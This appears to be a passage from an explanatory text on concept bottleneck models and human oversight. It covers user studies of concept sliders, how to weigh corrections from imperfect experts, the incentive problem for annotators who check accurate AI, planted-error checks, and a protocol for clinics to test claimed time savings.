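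The changes mostly made the concept values more accurate, but they did not clearly improve decisions. Experts who used the sliders diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, though the study had only 12 people and could have missed a real difference. Blackjack players who used the sliders did not make significantly better moves either. Seeing the concepts did help the players. With the accurate model, those who saw its concepts but couldn't change them chose the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for those who saw only its recommendation. With the less accurate model, the figures were 81.4% and 78.1%. If reading the concepts brings most of the benefit, a clinic could leave out the sliders and save the time people spend on them.

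People also used the sliders less as the sessions went on, except when the blackjack model had a concept wrong, where they kept making about two changes per case. This is the pattern one would want, with people exploring the model at first and later stepping in only when it makes a mistake. The researchers think some of the decline may be due to the novelty wearing off. Sessions of 10 photographs or 15 games are also too short to show what people would do after a month.

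When the experts left the concepts unchanged, they agreed with the model in 81.8% of cases, although it was right on only 70% of the images. The researchers take this as a sign of too much trust. When the experts changed a concept, they agreed with the model's original label 65.6% of the time. But people are more likely to adjust the concept sliders when they already disagree with the model, so the sliders may not have caused the lower agreement.

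### When the person may be wrong

An ordinary intervention treats the person's answer as certain. In the robots benchmark, the standard bottleneck's accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.0% when the simulated expert corrected every concept instead of at most one per robot. When the expert's answers were all true, accuracy stayed at about 92%.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, where the model learns when to defer an intervention to an expert who may be inaccurate. The basic trade-off is easy to calculate for one concept. Suppose the classifier gives irregular streaks a probability of 0.95, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time says that they are absent. If the two make independent errors, the odds of streaks become

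(0.95 / 0.05) × (0.20 / 0.80) = 4.75

which is a probability of 0.83. Streaks are still likely, but an ordinary intervention would set the value to 0. If the classifier had started at 0.60, the same answer would bring the probability down to 0.27, so it would make sense to accept it.

If answers are yes-or-no and errors are independent, overwriting the model's prediction is therefore a good idea only when the doctor's accuracy on that concept is higher than the model's confidence in its prediction. To apply this rule, the clinic needs accurate probabilities from the model and each doctor's accuracy on each concept. It can get both from the blind labels collected in the audit of machine labels, if a second doctor settles the disagreements. A clinic without these figures can ask for a second opinion when a doctor contradicts a very confident prediction.

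### Why people may stop checking

A person who checks an accurate model rarely finds an error. If one label in a hundred is wrong and checking each label takes 4 seconds, she finds an error about every seven minutes at best, and her results will be 99% correct even if she approves every label without looking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) analyses this situation for annotators whose pay depends on accuracy.

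In their model, the AI makes an error with probability p. The annotator chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs her c(e), and she then catches an AI error with probability q(e). The accuracy of her work is

1 − p(1 − q(e))

If the AI is wrong with probability p, more effort from the person checking its answers can raise the chance of a correct answer by at most p. Suppose she receives R for each correct answer. In a simple case, effort e gives her a probability q(e) = e of correcting an AI error, and she dislikes that effort as much as losing c(e) = e²/2 in pay. Her best choice is then e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.5 from her, the employer has to pay R = 5 per correct answer when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and R = 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time.

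Yin and colleagues prove that for any payment that grows linearly with accuracy, the expected cost rises at least in proportion to 1/p. They also prove that more complex rules don't solve the problem, because any payment that depends only on accuracy, including payments based on random spot checks or agreement with other annotators, has to grow without limit as p approaches zero.

They propose planting errors. With probability ρ, the program gives the annotator a task whose right answer the employer already knows, and shows her a wrong AI answer. She gets a bonus b if she corrects it. In the simple case, her best effort is now

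e = ρ · b

which doesn't depend on p. With errors planted in 5% of the tasks and a bonus of 10, she chooses an effort of 0.5 however accurate the AI is. The expected bonus is only 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per task, because she earns it only for planted errors that she catches.

The scheme works only if annotators can't tell the planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the AI's answers in realistic ways or reusing old cases in which people corrected the AI's mistakes. Old cases look more natural, but their supply is limited. Like other quality checks, planted tasks take time. If 5% of tasks are planted, they take up about one in every twenty hours of annotation.

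The theory assumes that annotators know the rates and work out the most profitable effort. A salaried dermatologist has other reasons to be careful, such as concern for her patients, so the payments may not matter to her. Planted errors are still useful because they measure how closely she checks. If she catches 30 of 40, her detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 59% to 87%. The clinic should tell doctors that some cases are planted and must keep those cases out of patients' records.

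### A short test protocol

A clinic can test a claimed saving in a few days of doctors' time:

1. Before starting, set the quality that the results must reach, such as 95% of melanomas sent for further evaluation, and choose a test set that doesn't contain the known shortcuts.
2. List the alternatives, which should include ordinary labels, randomly chosen corrections and at least one method that needs no explanation corrections. Give each alternative that uses people's time the same number of hours, with set-up and training included.
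3. Have the doctors who will do the work take part. Let each of them use the new method and the current one on different cases in alternating blocks, and let half of them start with the new method, because people get faster with practice.
4. Log the whole time from opening a case to finishing it, including cases where the doctor changes nothing and time spent waiting for the model.
5. Plant known errors in about 5% of the cases, and mix in cases where the model is right. Count how many errors each doctor catches and how many correct explanations she spoils.
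6. Compare the first and last blocks. If a doctor gets faster but catches fewer planted errors, she is checking less carefully, and the clinic shouldn't count the difference as time saved.
7. Retrain the model several times with each set of corrections, and measure its accuracy on the test set with and without further corrections from the doctors.
8. Calculate the saving separately for each doctor, then report the average with an interval. Suppose six doctors save an average of 12 seconds per case, with a standard deviation of 15 seconds between them. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about 4 seconds to a gain of 28, so the clinic needs more doctors before it can claim a saving.
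9. Divide the set-up time by the saving per case to find the number of cases at which the method pays for itself. At 12 seconds per case, 20 hours of set-up take 6,000 cases to recover.
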